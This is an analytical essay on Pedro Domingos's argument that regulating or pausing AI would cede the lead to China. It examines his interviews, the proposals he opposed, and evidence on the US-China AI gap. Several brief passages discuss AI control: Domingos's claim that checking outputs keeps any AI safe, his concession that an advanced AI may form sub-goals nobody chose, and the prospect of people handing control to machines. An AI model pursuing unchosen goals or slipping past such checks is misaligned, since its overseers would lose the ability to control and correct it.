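# Pedro Domingos's argument that slowing or regulating AI would hand the lead to China

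## Who Domingos is and how his China argument works

Pedro Domingos is a computer scientist who opposes most attempts to regulate artificial intelligence (AI) or pause its development. One of his reasons is that the United States is competing over AI with China, which has an authoritarian government, and may lose if it slows itself down. This argument is now common in American debates about AI policy. Domingos was making parts of it in 2018, several years before chatbots drew wide public attention to the subject.

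Domingos is from Lisbon. He received his doctorate from the University of California, Irvine, in 1997 and two years later joined the University of Washington in Seattle, where he is now professor emeritus. He works on machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Researchers know him for Markov logic networks, which combine formal logic with probability so that programs can reason from uncertain facts. IEEE.tv's *Pedro Domingos*, a short biography, credits him with helping to start several subfields of machine learning and data science. He is known to the wider public for *The Master Algorithm* (2015), a popular book that sorts AI researchers into five "tribes" and argues that human-level AI will require combining their methods. In 2024 he published a novel, *2040: A Silicon Valley Satire*.

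The AI race is the competition between the United States and China to have the most capable AI and to use it most widely. A country's lead is how far its best AI is ahead of the other's, usually measured in months. Safety regulation means legal duties on AI developers that aim to prevent serious harm, such as testing, disclosure or liability for damage. A pause goes further and halts advanced AI development. It is unilateral if one country stops while others continue, and coordinated if countries agree to stop, with checks that each one complies. Many people who want a pause fear existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. They associate this risk mainly with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of an adult human's cognitive abilities.

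### The Der Spiegel interview

Domingos discussed the rivalry with China at length in *The Power of the Algorithms*, an April 2018 interview with the German news magazine Der Spiegel. The interviewers opened with Vladimir Putin's remark that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. Domingos said that, "realistically", he agreed. He said that an arms race was under way, that one of the players could win it within twenty years, and that China was more likely to win than Russia. He did not rank China against the United States. If China won, he said, it might not formally control the world but would do so in effect, because it would rule the "cyberworld".

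Domingos gave an economic reason why software would confer that kind of power. He argued that AI lowers the cost of knowledge by orders of magnitude, and that one good machine-learning system can do the work of a million people, whether in commerce or in cyberespionage. He asked his audience to imagine a country that produces a thousand times more knowledge than another. These round numbers are illustrative, and he gave no calculation to support them.

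He was much less impressed by AI as it stood in 2018. He told the magazine that Siri and Alexa had no intelligence and that the idea that AI could already sway elections sounded far-fetched. A Facebook user was worth about $50 a year to the company and spent perhaps $50,000, so he reckoned that the company's machine learning influenced 0.1 percent of what the user did. His claim about ruling the world is therefore a forecast about much stronger systems than those of 2018.

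The interview came about because viewers of Xi Jinping's new year's speech for 2018, broadcast on Chinese state television, spotted *The Master Algorithm* on his bookshelf, near Marx's *Capital* and the selected works of Mao. Domingos took this as a message that China's leadership believed in AI, and he was not very surprised, since the government had already announced that it wanted to dominate the field. He found it exciting because China was developing fast and the rest of the world could benefit from its AI too. He also found it scary because an authoritarian government was "going full tilt on using AI to control their population", and he thought people were seeing only the beginning.

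Domingos thought AI suited authoritarian governments like China's for several reasons. Many of China's top officials are engineers, and he thought they saw society as an engineering problem, a machine to build so that it behaves as they want. He also considered computers ideal bureaucrats, able to keep tabs on everybody. A computer "just executes" its orders, whereas a soldier in most Western countries may lawfully refuse an order he thinks is wrong. Domingos said the Soviet Union lost to democracy and capitalism, but he asked the interviewers to imagine what it could have done with modern algorithms. He said "we have a problem" if authoritarians get more out of AI than democracies do.

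Domingos was fairly balanced about China's chances of taking the lead. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, had predicted that China would be ahead by 2025 because Beijing had a concerted strategy, and Domingos called this entirely conceivable. American companies were still ahead when that year ended. China had a huge pool of data, but he suspected that much of it was homogeneous and redundant. Its disregard for privacy could be a handicap as well as an advantage, because cancer patients who distrust the system may withhold records that researchers need. America's strength was the path from government-funded basic research through universities to startups and investors. He seemed more troubled by the relation between companies and the state. The biggest technology firms owed allegiance to nobody, he said, but would sooner or later come under more national control. This might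 favour China, where government and companies "help each other with little compunction".

In 2018, Domingos accepted some regulation, though he disliked Europe's approach and thought no law could be detailed enough to match what algorithms do. He was open to limits on what he called overly crude objective functions. An objective function is the quantity that a developer sets a system to maximise, such as the time people spend on Facebook. He suggested that the law could make companies add social goals to it, such as the truth of what the system spreads.

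### Later interviews

Domingos returned to the theme in March 2019 on a podcast by the journalist Craig S. Smith. According to Smith's description at Eye on AI (2019), Domingos "believes strongly" that the great powers are in an AI arms race, with DARPA, the American military's research agency, on one side and China's military and industry on the other. Domingos himself had told Der Spiegel that the US Department of Defense funded a lot of his research.

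In 2021 Domingos appeared on *The Hype, the Hope, and the Practical Realities of Artificial Intelligence*, a podcast from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank that favours new technology. Asked what the new Biden administration should do about AI, he said he was worried that American technology companies and the government did not work together as they should. He said they collaborated more in China, "perversely, partly because they have no choice". A generation of American engineers, he said, thought working for defence was evil, which he found ironic because the internet and Google would not exist without defence work. He wanted to ban humans from combat, not machines, and said that in fifty years a military without AI would have no hope against one that had it.

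On that occasion, Domingos recommended federal money for basic research across many approaches, far more people who understand AI, and projects on the scale of the moon landing, such as a household robot. His model was the Cold War, which he thought America won partly because government seeded an ecosystem of technology and business much larger than itself. He also wanted government to monitor the technology companies, preferably with its own AI systems, and to set limits that an AI's objectives must satisfy. So in 2021 he cited the rivalry with China as a reason for the state to do more, and did not use it to argue against regulation.

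His language about regulation has hardened since. In a September 2024 interview with the Portuguese news agency Lusa, published by Notícias ao Minuto as *Pedro Domingos*, he said that the way governments regulate AI is in general "completely wrong, particularly in Europe". When *2040* was new, the podcast *Machine Learning Street Talk* titled its episode with him *AI should NOT be regulated at all!* and presented the line as his. That position is hard to reconcile with the social goals he wanted to write into law six years earlier.

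### The argument in six steps

Domingos has made his case in pieces, in interviews and short posts. Put in order, the pieces form a six-step argument, and he has stated some steps much more clearly than others.

1. Leadership in AI brings decisive power. Domingos states this in 2018, when he agrees with Putin.
2. China is a serious contender for that leadership. He states this too, in the same interview.
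3. A Chinese lead would be bad, because China's government uses AI to control people. He states both the fear and the reason for it in 2018.
4. Regulation or a pause slows America down. This step is partly a reconstruction. Domingos says that regulation is misguided and that AI moves too fast for legislators, but in the 2018 and 2021 interviews he does not say that American rules would cost America its lead.
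5. China would not slow down too. This is a reconstruction from a general remark, made in 2023, about governments that act in bad faith.
6. Slowing down brings little safety in return. He states this in 2021 and again in 2023, mostly about the danger that AI escapes human control.

The remark behind the fifth step comes from the London Futurists Podcast, where Domingos discussed an open letter of March 2023 that asked for a six-month pause. In Calum Chace's written summary of the conversation, *Pedro Domingos*, he argues that cyber criminals and governments acting in bad faith will build better AI whatever the good actors do. He compares stopping only the good actors to ruling that police cars may never improve while criminals drive faster and faster. The summary does not mention China, though readers who know the 2018 interview can easily infer it. The analogy works against a unilateral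 pause, but it leaves out that states, unlike criminals and police, sometimes sign agreements with each other. A coordinated pause would use such an agreement to try to make the fifth step false.

Step four has a similar gap. In 2018 Domingos said that Europe was missing out on AI to an extent, and a few answers later that it had too much regulation, but he did not say that the regulation was the cause. Even if a rule is foolish, showing that it would hand China the lead requires knowing roughly how much it slows developers and how large the lead is. A testing requirement that delays a company by two weeks is very different from a year-long halt, and Domingos does not distinguish between them in these interviews.

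The six steps amount to a comparison of two dangers. Slowing down makes a Chinese lead more likely but may make an AI catastrophe less likely. If that catastrophe is human extinction, even a small reduction in its probability could justify losing considerable ground to China. Domingos therefore needs the sixth step to show that the risk is not just smaller than pause advocates believe, but so small, so distant, or so easy to handle later that slowing down now would have almost no benefit.

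### Why he expects little safety from slowing down

Part of his answer concerns when AGI might arrive, which Domingos puts at "a hundred years – give or take an order of magnitude", or anywhere from ten years to a thousand. Taken at face value, this would mean he doesn't know, and AGI could arrive in the early 2030s. But Chace also reports that Domingos put the chance of AGI within ten years at about the chance of his being struck by lightning, which he doesn't worry about at all. The second statement expresses much more confidence than the first, and the argument against a pause depends on it.

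His reasons come from his view of the science. He told ITIF in 2021 that the field had come a thousand miles and had a million more to go. He thought deep learning, the layered neural networks behind today's leading systems, had a ceiling "far below AGI". He described AI as still in its Galileo phase and thought it would take a hundred Newtons to finish the job. In 2023, after large language models had arrived, he still held that even a hybrid of all five tribes' methods would fall short. His example was that a person who has seen a couple of pictures of one breed of dog can recognise other breeds as dogs, an ability that he thought no tribe had a clear path to reproducing. He also argued that science advances in bursts separated by long fallow periods, so he saw no reason to assume that the current pace would continue.

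Yet Domingos had also said in 2021 that anyone who confidently predicts when AI will match the brain is probably making it up. He allowed that a fairly simple learning algorithm might be found within ten years and bring AI most of the way to matching the brain, though he thought its effects could then take a century to spread. If the date is that unpredictable, the lightning comparison looks too strong.

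The other part of his answer, which he considers more important, does not depend on dates. He told ITIF that even if AGI were around the corner, there would be no reason to panic, because people would stay in control of it. In his view, people who fear AI hear the word "intelligence" and project human traits such as emotions, consciousness and a will to power onto the machine. He sees AI as a tool whose makers write its objective function. He compared this with DNA, which controls the animals it produces without understanding anything about them, although contraception suggests that such control can be loose. He had already written in *Artificial Intelligence Will Serve Humans, Not Enslave Them* (Scientific American, September 2018) that the master algorithm would not bring about a new, dominant race of machines.

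He backs this with an idea from computer science. AI, he says, is about solving NP-complete problems, which he describes as problems that take exponential time to solve but only polynomial time to check. As such a problem grows, finding an answer soon takes too much work, while checking a proposed answer stays manageable. Suppose someone wants to know whether some of sixty whole numbers add up to exactly a given total. There are 2 to the power of 60 possible selections, more than a billion billion, which is far too many to try. But if a machine proposes a selection, a person can check it with at most 59 additions. Domingos concludes that one could apply infinite intelligence to a problem and stay safe, since people need only check that the solution is what they want.

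With the sixty numbers, the person checking knows exactly what counts as a right answer. "What we want" from a cancer treatment or an economic policy is much harder to write down, and some of the consequences may show up only years later. Domingos recognizes at least part of this difficulty. In the same *Scientific American* article, he warned that AIs are liable to give people what they asked for instead of what they wanted. By 2023 he had also conceded that an advanced AI may develop sub-goals that nobody chose. His remedy was to check its outputs constantly for violations of the limits people have set, and he speculated that this checking might one day be the full-time job of most humans.

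Domingos does take one way of losing control seriously. He told Der Spiegel that machines will not revolt, but that people might voluntarily hand control to them because they seem objective and have access to more data. History shows how readily people obey leaders and gods. Even then, he said, whoever controls the AI would really be making the decisions, and he asked whether that would be "us" or Xi Jinping. His confidence about control thus strengthens the China argument in his own eyes, because if AI always does what its owner wants, the danger comes from the owner.

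## The proposals he has used it against

Domingos has opposed Europe's data law, bans on military AI, a six-month pause on large models and, by 2024, AI regulation in general. He has seldom named China in these arguments, referring instead to enemy armies, bad actors or totalitarian regimes. He also raises objections that have nothing to do with other countries.

### Europe's data law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, took effect in May 2018, a month after Domingos criticised it in Der Spiegel, and is still in force. Part of it covers decisions that a computer makes alone and that seriously affect someone, such as refusing a loan. The person can contest the decision, and the company must provide "meaningful information about the logic involved".

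Domingos told Der Spiegel that the law put too much value on explainability, meaning knowing why an algorithm made a given decision. He said he would rather have a cancer diagnosis system that is right 90 percent of the time and explains nothing than one that is right 80 percent of the time and explains itself. When the interviewers asked why he couldn't have both, he said that the best learning algorithms are neural networks, which can handle far more complexity than people can but are opaque even to experts.

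Among a thousand patients, the opaque system would get 100 diagnoses wrong and the explainable one 200. To match the opaque system, doctors reading the explanations would have to catch half of those 200 errors without overturning any correct diagnoses. That would be hard, though an explanation can sometimes expose an error at once, for instance by showing that the system reacted to a mark left by the scanner. The example depends on the ten-point gap, which Domingos made up. With a gap of one point, many patients might prefer the explanation.

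Domingos concluded that the law should not limit people to fully explainable algorithms. This is a reasonable objection to a ban on opaque algorithms, but the GDPR does not ban them. The GDPR's provisions on automated decisions often would not apply to his example either, because a doctor normally makes the final diagnosis.

China came up in this part of the interview when the interviewers asked whether Europeans were losing out to "the autocrats". Domingos replied that Europe was missing out because it used AI in fewer areas than the United States and China, which both used it in many, such as medical research and traffic management. The closest he came to explaining the difference was to describe European pessimism. He had just returned from a conference in Berlin where every other session was about something to fear, and his literary agent had correctly predicted that *The Master Algorithm*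 would sell all over the world except in France and Germany. He was comparing Europe with two countries that used AI more, one of them a democracy, and was not warning that privacy law would put China ahead of America. His complaint about accuracy does not depend on whether China has AI.

### Bans on military AI

The rivalry matters much more to Domingos's comments on weapons. Campaigners have long wanted an international ban on weapons that choose and attack targets without a human decision. Governments had been discussing limits at the United Nations since 2014 but had not agreed on a treaty when Domingos spoke to ITIF in March 2021. He thought people who wanted to ban AI from the military had a paranoid fear of killer robots rampaging through the streets.

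His first reason was that an army without AI would be in a hopeless position. His second was humanitarian. He argued that each soldier replaced by a machine is one fewer person in harm's way, and that a well-designed weapon should kill fewer bystanders and never act in anger.

Domingos did not say whose army he had in mind. His host, ITIF's president Rob Atkinson, added that China and Russia were working on such weapons and would get them. This is a strong argument against one country giving up military AI alone, but a much weaker one against a treaty that all the major powers obey, because then nobody would face an army with AI. Domingos did not discuss such a treaty, though he could still make his humanitarian case against it and doubt that the powers would obey.

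He also opposed breaking up the large technology companies, citing network effects, which make a service more useful as more people join it. He did not appeal to China, though he had just said that Chinese companies and their government cooperate better than their American counterparts do.

### The six-month pause

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter about AI. The signatories, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted a public and verifiable pause that included all key actors, and they wanted governments to impose one if the labs did not act quickly. Labs and independent experts were to use the time to develop shared safety protocols.

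Domingos tweeted that the letter was an April Fools' joke that a glitch had released a few days early. Chace, in *Should AI research be paused?*, also reports three serious criticisms. Domingos thought the alarm about existential risk was out of all proportion to what current AI could do. He could understand laypeople making this mistake, but he was shocked and disappointed that experts had signed. He also ridiculed the letter's warnings that language models would flood the internet with misinformation or soon destroy all human jobs. Finally, he laughed at the idea that experts and regulators could deal with such threats in six months and make AI safe beyond reasonable doubt. He pointed out that the internet is more than half a century old and people are still far from agreeing how to regulate it.

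His criticism of current AI does not fully address the proposal, because the signatories wanted to stop the training of systems stronger than GPT-4. The relevant question is how quickly AI was likely to improve. Jérémie Harris, a co-founder of Gladstone AI, pressed Domingos on this in a 2023 debate on the Canadian programme *The Agenda*, which the Rotman School of Management published in condensed form. Harris argued that more data and processing power might produce human-level or even superhuman AI, and that if this was even roughly possible, people had to prepare for it. Domingos replied that he expected human-level AI eventually, but that it "won't happen tomorrow".

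The comparison with the internet can instead support a longer pause, if six months is much too short to agree on safety rules. Chace describes a separate camp around Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who wanted a strictly enforced ban on further research until someone could assure its safety, however long that took. Yudkowsky could accept everything Domingos says about slow regulators. Domingos rejects the longer pause too because he thinks the danger is small, so his objection that six months is too short adds little to his case.

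On *The Agenda* he put more weight on the harm a pause would do. He called the letter "a piece of hysteria" and said that AI was not moving fast enough. He asked whether, if AI could help cure cancer, people wanted the cure years from now or yesterday. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor at the University of Toronto who had signed the letter, answered that she wanted those benefits too, but that medical research follows rules, with clinical trials before a treatment reaches patients. Domingos thought this was a poor model because people die when drug approval is slow. Hadfield did not think it essential to stop progress either, and said she had signed so that people would have this kind of conversation.

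He also argued that a pause would make AI less safe. In his view, the biggest problem with AI in 2023 was that incompetent systems were making decisions that hurt people. His examples, as Chace reports them, were decisions about who gets a loan and who goes to jail. He thought the remedy was to make the systems smarter, which a pause would prevent. This argument is plausible for a program that misjudges loan applications, but making a system smarter does not help if it is dangerous because it is competent, such as one that helps a criminal write malware.

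### Police cars and bad actors

The rivalry with China becomes relevant only with Domingos's police-car comparison, in which the criminals include governments acting in bad faith. The comparison follows the same reasoning as his China argument, that if a restraint binds only the people one trusts, the others gain on them. If China is one of those governments, the comparison becomes an argument against a unilateral American pause.

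Domingos said at the Rotman School of Management debate that "we have to face the problem of AI in the hands of totalitarian regimes" and that democracies needed to make better use of the technology. Harris was the one who named China. He said it had used powerful AI systems to interfere in Taiwan's elections, and he took this as a reason for more caution, because stronger systems would let malicious users do more damage. Both men considered malicious use a serious danger, but they disagreed about whether to respond by moving faster or by controlling the technology more tightly.

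Harris also said that the most advanced AI needed processing budgets of hundreds of millions of dollars, which gives governments ways to stop it from spreading. He did not direct this point at the police-car comparison, but it applies there too. Few criminals have that kind of money, so they mostly depend on models that richer developers have built, which they can misuse, steal or adapt. If every such developer stopped, criminals' AI would also improve much more slowly. The comparison therefore holds only if at least one rich developer carries on and its models are ones others can use or fear. China is the obvious candidate, so Domingos's argument relies on China, or a country like it, more than his wording suggests.

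The signatories asked for a pause that included all key actors, but Domingos attacked one that bound only the good ones. He could fairly have objected that nobody had explained how to verify that a lab in China had paused, but better verification methods could answer that objection.

His fear of bad actors is also in tension with his enthusiasm for wide access. In the *Agenda* debate he praised OpenAI and said that the best way to make AI safe was to put it in everybody's hands, so that they could all find the bugs. Everybody includes criminals and totalitarian regimes, so presumably he thinks that defenders gain more from access than attackers do. He said that society would need "AI cops" to deal with AI criminals, and the programme notes for *Against pausing AI research*, the London Futurists podcast episode that Chace summarised, list using AI to prevent its own misuse as a topic. Defenders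 may have the advantage with software bugs, which the owner can fix once someone has found them. This is less clear with surveillance, because the people being watched cannot fix anything by having their own chatbot.

No leading lab paused, but in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the industry must slow itself down, as Stan reported in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026).

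### Regulation in general

By August 2024, when *Machine Learning Street Talk* released *AI should NOT be regulated at all!*, Domingos's target had become much broader. The conversation runs for more than two hours and covers regulation for about six minutes, starting at 1:29:12. According to the programme's description, he is sceptical of current efforts to regulate AI and wants development to go faster. Neither the description nor the list of topics mentions China.

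At the time, California was debating SB 1047, a state bill on large AI models. According to the *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), the bill would have required developers of these models, and companies supplying the computing power to train them, to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm, overseen by a new state board. Fortune (2024) reported that opponents thought the bill was vague, bad for startups and open-source developers, and likely to let China take the lead. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, called it "a light touch, basic safety bill". The governor vetoed it on 29 September 2024. The debate shows that people were using the China argument against regulation that summer, but the programme's outline does not mention the bill, and the opponents' statements are not evidence of Domingos's views.

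The episode's title sounds more absolute than his position a year earlier. In the Rotman School of Management debate, he said that society can and should regulate specific applications of AI, as it regulates cars, planes and the nuclear industry, but that regulating AI itself made as little sense as regulating quantum mechanics. If the title refers only to AI itself, the two positions are compatible. But the distinction is hard to apply to a general-purpose model, because the same system may write poems for one user and malware for another. A regulator who waits for a specific application may learn of it only after it has done harm.

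His other objection is that legislation is too slow and rigid. He told ITIF in 2021 that even a 1,000-page bill could not set out how to regulate AI. In 2023 he added that nobody knows what "a real AI" will look like, so regulating in advance is almost guaranteed to be a mistake. His alternative is for government AIs to watch over the companies' systems. He saw the beginnings of this in finance, where AI already helps to monitor compliance. Hadfield agreed with him about using AI to regulate AI, but she also wanted something simpler, a national registry where developers would confidentially tell the government what models they have and how they trained them. His objection hardly applies to a registry, which does not require lawmakers to predict what AI will become. A registry would also give the people running the government's AIs some idea of what to look for.

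### What would remain without China

Domingos would have little reason to change his mind about most of these proposals even if China dropped out of AI. He would still prefer the more accurate diagnosis and still think that AI moves too fast for legislators. A coordinated pause would remove the problem of the police cars, but in his view it would also delay cures and leave stupid systems as they are, all to prevent a danger he considers remote. Military AI is the clearest exception, because his main argument there depends on there being an armed opponent.

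His opposition therefore rests mostly on a judgement about the technology. The notes to *ChatGPT runs for president*, his return visit to the London Futurists podcast, call him a "trenchant critic" of exaggerated claims about today's AI and of calls to constrain it. The two views support each other, because if AI is nowhere near dangerous, there is little to gain from restraining it. People who think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe will not accept that reasoning. To persuade them that America should keep developing it, he would have to rely much more heavily on the argument about China.

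## Whether there is a race and what leading it is worth

Domingos's argument about China starts from the claims that leading in AI brings decisive power, that China could take the lead, and that a Chinese lead would be bad. The second claim is the easiest to check. In late 2026 China's best models are some months behind America's, and China has far less computing power. But it has plenty of electricity, it leads in robots, and some American companies use its models.

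### How far apart the two countries are

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score of a model's capability. It found that between 2023 and the end of 2025, American developers built every top-scoring model and Chinese models trailed by seven months on average. The gap ranged from four to 14 months.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) got a similar figure in April 2026 when it evaluated V4 Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. CAISI (2026) put the model about eight months behind the frontier, while DeepSeek's own results implied a gap of about two months. DeepSeek selected the benchmarks it reported, whereas CAISI fixed its list in advance and included some tests that are not public. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of difficult science questions, DeepSeek's model scored 90 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored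 96. On CAISI's unpublished test of moving software from one programming language to another, they scored 44 and 78.

Public tests tend to make trailing models look closer to the leader than they are. The test questions can end up in a model's training data, and once two models both score above 90 percent, their scores can't differ by much even if one is clearly better. CAISI's overall score accounts for the difficulty of each task. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek's model 800, and each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. If DeepSeek's model had an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93 percent of the time.

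This helps to explain why some reports describe the two countries as nearly level. Caixin Global (2026) reported that Stanford's AI Index put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent. 박 (2026), in *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권*, reported that in October 2026 the rating firm Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, fourth in the world and three points behind the best American model. A few points can represent many months of work, so these figures do not contradict CAISI's. Estimates of the gap in months from autumn 2026 also vary. A Mozilla report covered in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* put it at four months, while Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, put it at as many as nine.

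The gap in compute, the processing power available to train and run AI models, is much wider. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, examined one of China's largest AI data centres, which the chipmaker Huawei runs in Inner Mongolia. They used satellite images of the cooling units to work out how much power the buildings could use, and estimated which Huawei chips would fill them. They concluded that the site has the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The estimate is rough, with a range of 36,000 to 141,000 chips, or about 3 to 12 percent of Colossus 2's capacity.

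One site does not represent the whole country, and China also has chips that Huawei did not make. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in compute equivalent to 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's total, though the true number could be less than half or more than double that. Domestic production is unlikely to close the gap soon. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) multiplied the number of chips each company makes by their performance and found that Huawei will produce roughly 1/25 as much compute as Nvidia.

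China's greatest advantage is its electricity supply. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes a vast expansion of that supply that could help China narrow the gap. Cheap power makes it easier to run inefficient chips, and China needs more of them because matching one Nvidia B200 takes about three of Huawei's 910Cs. But cheap power cannot make up for a shortage of chips.

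It is harder to say which country leads in adoption. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together. But many Chinese companies release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run without paying the developer. These models can also be cheap to run. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of seven benchmarks. In October 2025 Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said his company relied heavily on Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and called it fast and cheap.

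It is unclear how much power this gives China. A company that runs a downloaded model on its own servers does not depend on Beijing to keep it working, and CAISI ran DeepSeek's model on Nvidia chips. But a downloaded Chinese model may contain security flaws or political censorship, and its popularity draws developers towards Chinese technology. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, defined winning as having the world run on American technology. By that definition, China's progress is more worrying than it would seem from its eight-month lag.

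China's AI industry also does not depend on one company. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) counts three leading American developers and dozens of strong Chinese ones. Domingos was therefore right in 2018 to take China seriously as a contender.

### Whether both countries want the same thing

Domingos calls the competition an arms race, which suggests that both sides want the same weapon. Several China specialists disagree. In *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*, Chan (2026) told a House committee that Chinese policymakers were not aiming for AGI. Their main national strategy, the AI+ plan, never mentions it. Under the plan, officials are to put AI into manufacturing, health care and other sectors, in the hope of raising productivity. The five-year plan of March 2026 does mention exploring paths to general AI, but only cautiously, according to Transformer's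 *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace argued on a podcast from the Center for Humane Technology that a government that wanted to concentrate its limited supply of advanced chips on one giant AGI project would not encourage officials all over the country to use them for hospitals and factories. He could not rule out a secret project, but his fellow guest, the technology analyst Selina Xu, thought that intelligence agencies or Nvidia would notice smuggling on the scale it would need.

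This is decent evidence about China's current priorities, but it may be weak evidence about its ambitions. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that betting everything on compute would make little sense for Chinese labs because they have fewer chips and less capital. If scarcity explains China's restraint, more chips could change its strategy. Some Chinese developers already want AGI, including DeepSeek's founder, who seems to think about it much as OpenAI's Sam Altman does.

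Some of those who warned about a race with China also stood to benefit from the warning. American fears grew sharply in 2017, when China published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. That year Altman told US intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would make America fall behind Chinese competitors. In 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that used the same argument against California's SB 1047. Transformer also describes defence contractors that warned about China while winning large Pentagon contracts.

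Domingos was also making his argument in 2018, and the Pentagon funded some of his research, but nothing in this history connects him to the lobbying. A company's interest in a claim is a reason to check the claim, but it doesn't make it false. The critics have interests too. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, a foundation concerned with catastrophic risks from AI. Under its earlier name, the foundation also funded think tanks that shaped Washington's chip controls on China.

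The United States and China are rivals in AI even if their governments want different things from it. China is developing the whole chain from chips to applications, and buyers have paid for hundreds of thousands of smuggled processors. Sheehan, who rejects the idea of a shared race to AGI, says the Chinese government also asks how AI can give the party greater control. A country can gain economic and military power by using AI widely without building the most capable model. The governments' different goals are therefore a good reason to doubt that the two countries are racing to AGI, but a weaker reason to doubt Domingos's general claim that they are competing for power through AI.

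### Whether a lead is decisive

According to Transformer, three ideas became popular together in Washington after the release of ChatGPT: AGI was near, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever got there first would gain a "decisive strategic advantage", or lasting dominance. The reasoning depends on AI speeding up its own development. Suppose China is seven months behind when American AI becomes good enough to make AI research four times faster. By the time China reaches the same point, America has made 28 months' worth of progress at the old speed. American AI may have sped up research again by then, which would widen the gap further. In this kind of race, even a slight lead when AI starts speeding up research could matter enormously.

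Without that feedback, AI is more like ordinary technological competition. If both countries progress at the same constant speed, China stays seven months behind and will have America's current capabilities in seven months. Followers can also see which methods worked and skip many of the failed experiments. Epoch AI's figures for 2023 to 2025 fit this pattern better, since the gap widened and narrowed but American developers did not pull away for good. The figures don't rule out a runaway lead later, when AI does more of the research.

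Even a large technical lead may not let a country dominate its rivals. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945, but that did not stop the Soviet Union from developing its own and testing one in 1949. Advanced AI might be more useful than the bomb was for sabotaging a competitor, but that claim needs a separate argument.

Domingos can't easily argue that the race has a finish line, because he expects AGI to take a century or so. An eight-month lead is less than 1 percent of that time, and it would be only about 7 percent of the wait if AGI were ten years away. The lead could change hands several times before then, and the fallow periods he expects between bursts of progress would give a follower time to catch up. So his reasons for not fearing AI also weaken the usual reason for thinking that a short lead decides everything. People who expect AI to improve itself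 rapidly can consistently believe in a finish line, but they also have the most reason to worry about losing control of AI before reaching it.

His best reply is that a country does not need AGI to gain power from AI. In *Der Spiegel* he talked about producing knowledge and spying, and AI is already useful for both. Hacking is the best-documented case. In July 2026 the British and American government testing bodies (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026) ran Moonshot's Kimi K3 on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 finished it in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models had finished it in six and seven. The simulated network had no active defenders, so real targets would often be harder. On 41 tasks that involved exploiting flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, the strongest models gained the most dangerous kind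 of access in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none.

In cybersecurity, a lead of months can have lasting value because stolen secrets remain stolen after the other side catches up. But the lead may not last long. By October, according to 박, Artificial Analysis ranked a DeepSeek model second in the world for cybersecurity, although the tests behind that ranking may measure something different. The country with the best AI is also not always the one that benefits from it. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used its coding tool, Claude Code, against about thirty organisations, with AI doing most of the work.

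Compute may matter more for producing knowledge than a few months' lead in capability. If one AI system can do the work of many researchers, a country with seven times the compute can run roughly seven times as many of them. That would give America a much larger advantage than the lag in models suggests. But research has to turn into products, factories and weapons before it brings power, and Domingos himself said in 2021 that the effects of AI that matched the brain could take a century to spread. If he is right, the country that uses AI best could gain more than the one that invents it. *How China Caught Up on AI—and May Now Win the Future* (Campbell, 2026) describes how China is betting on adoption. The first step of Domingos's argument is convincing if it means that AI brings great power gradually, but much less so if it means that one country will soon win.

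### Whether a Chinese lead would be worse

Good evidence supports Domingos's claim that China's government uses AI to control people. In *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), Human Rights Watch analysed an app that connected police in Xinjiang to a mass-surveillance system, and found that the system flagged people for lawful behaviour, such as using too much electricity or not socialising with neighbours. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja and colleagues compared records of unrest across China with government purchases of facial recognition. Local governments bought more of it after unrest, and the purchases reduced later unrest. The companies that won contracts also became more innovative, including in commercial products. This fits Domingos's suspicion that AI suits authoritarian governments, though the study did not compare China with democracies.

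Chinese rules require chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", so the models themselves are censored. In an earlier evaluation, from September 2025, CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models it tested. Companies that build on these models may pass some of the censorship and misleading narratives on to their users.

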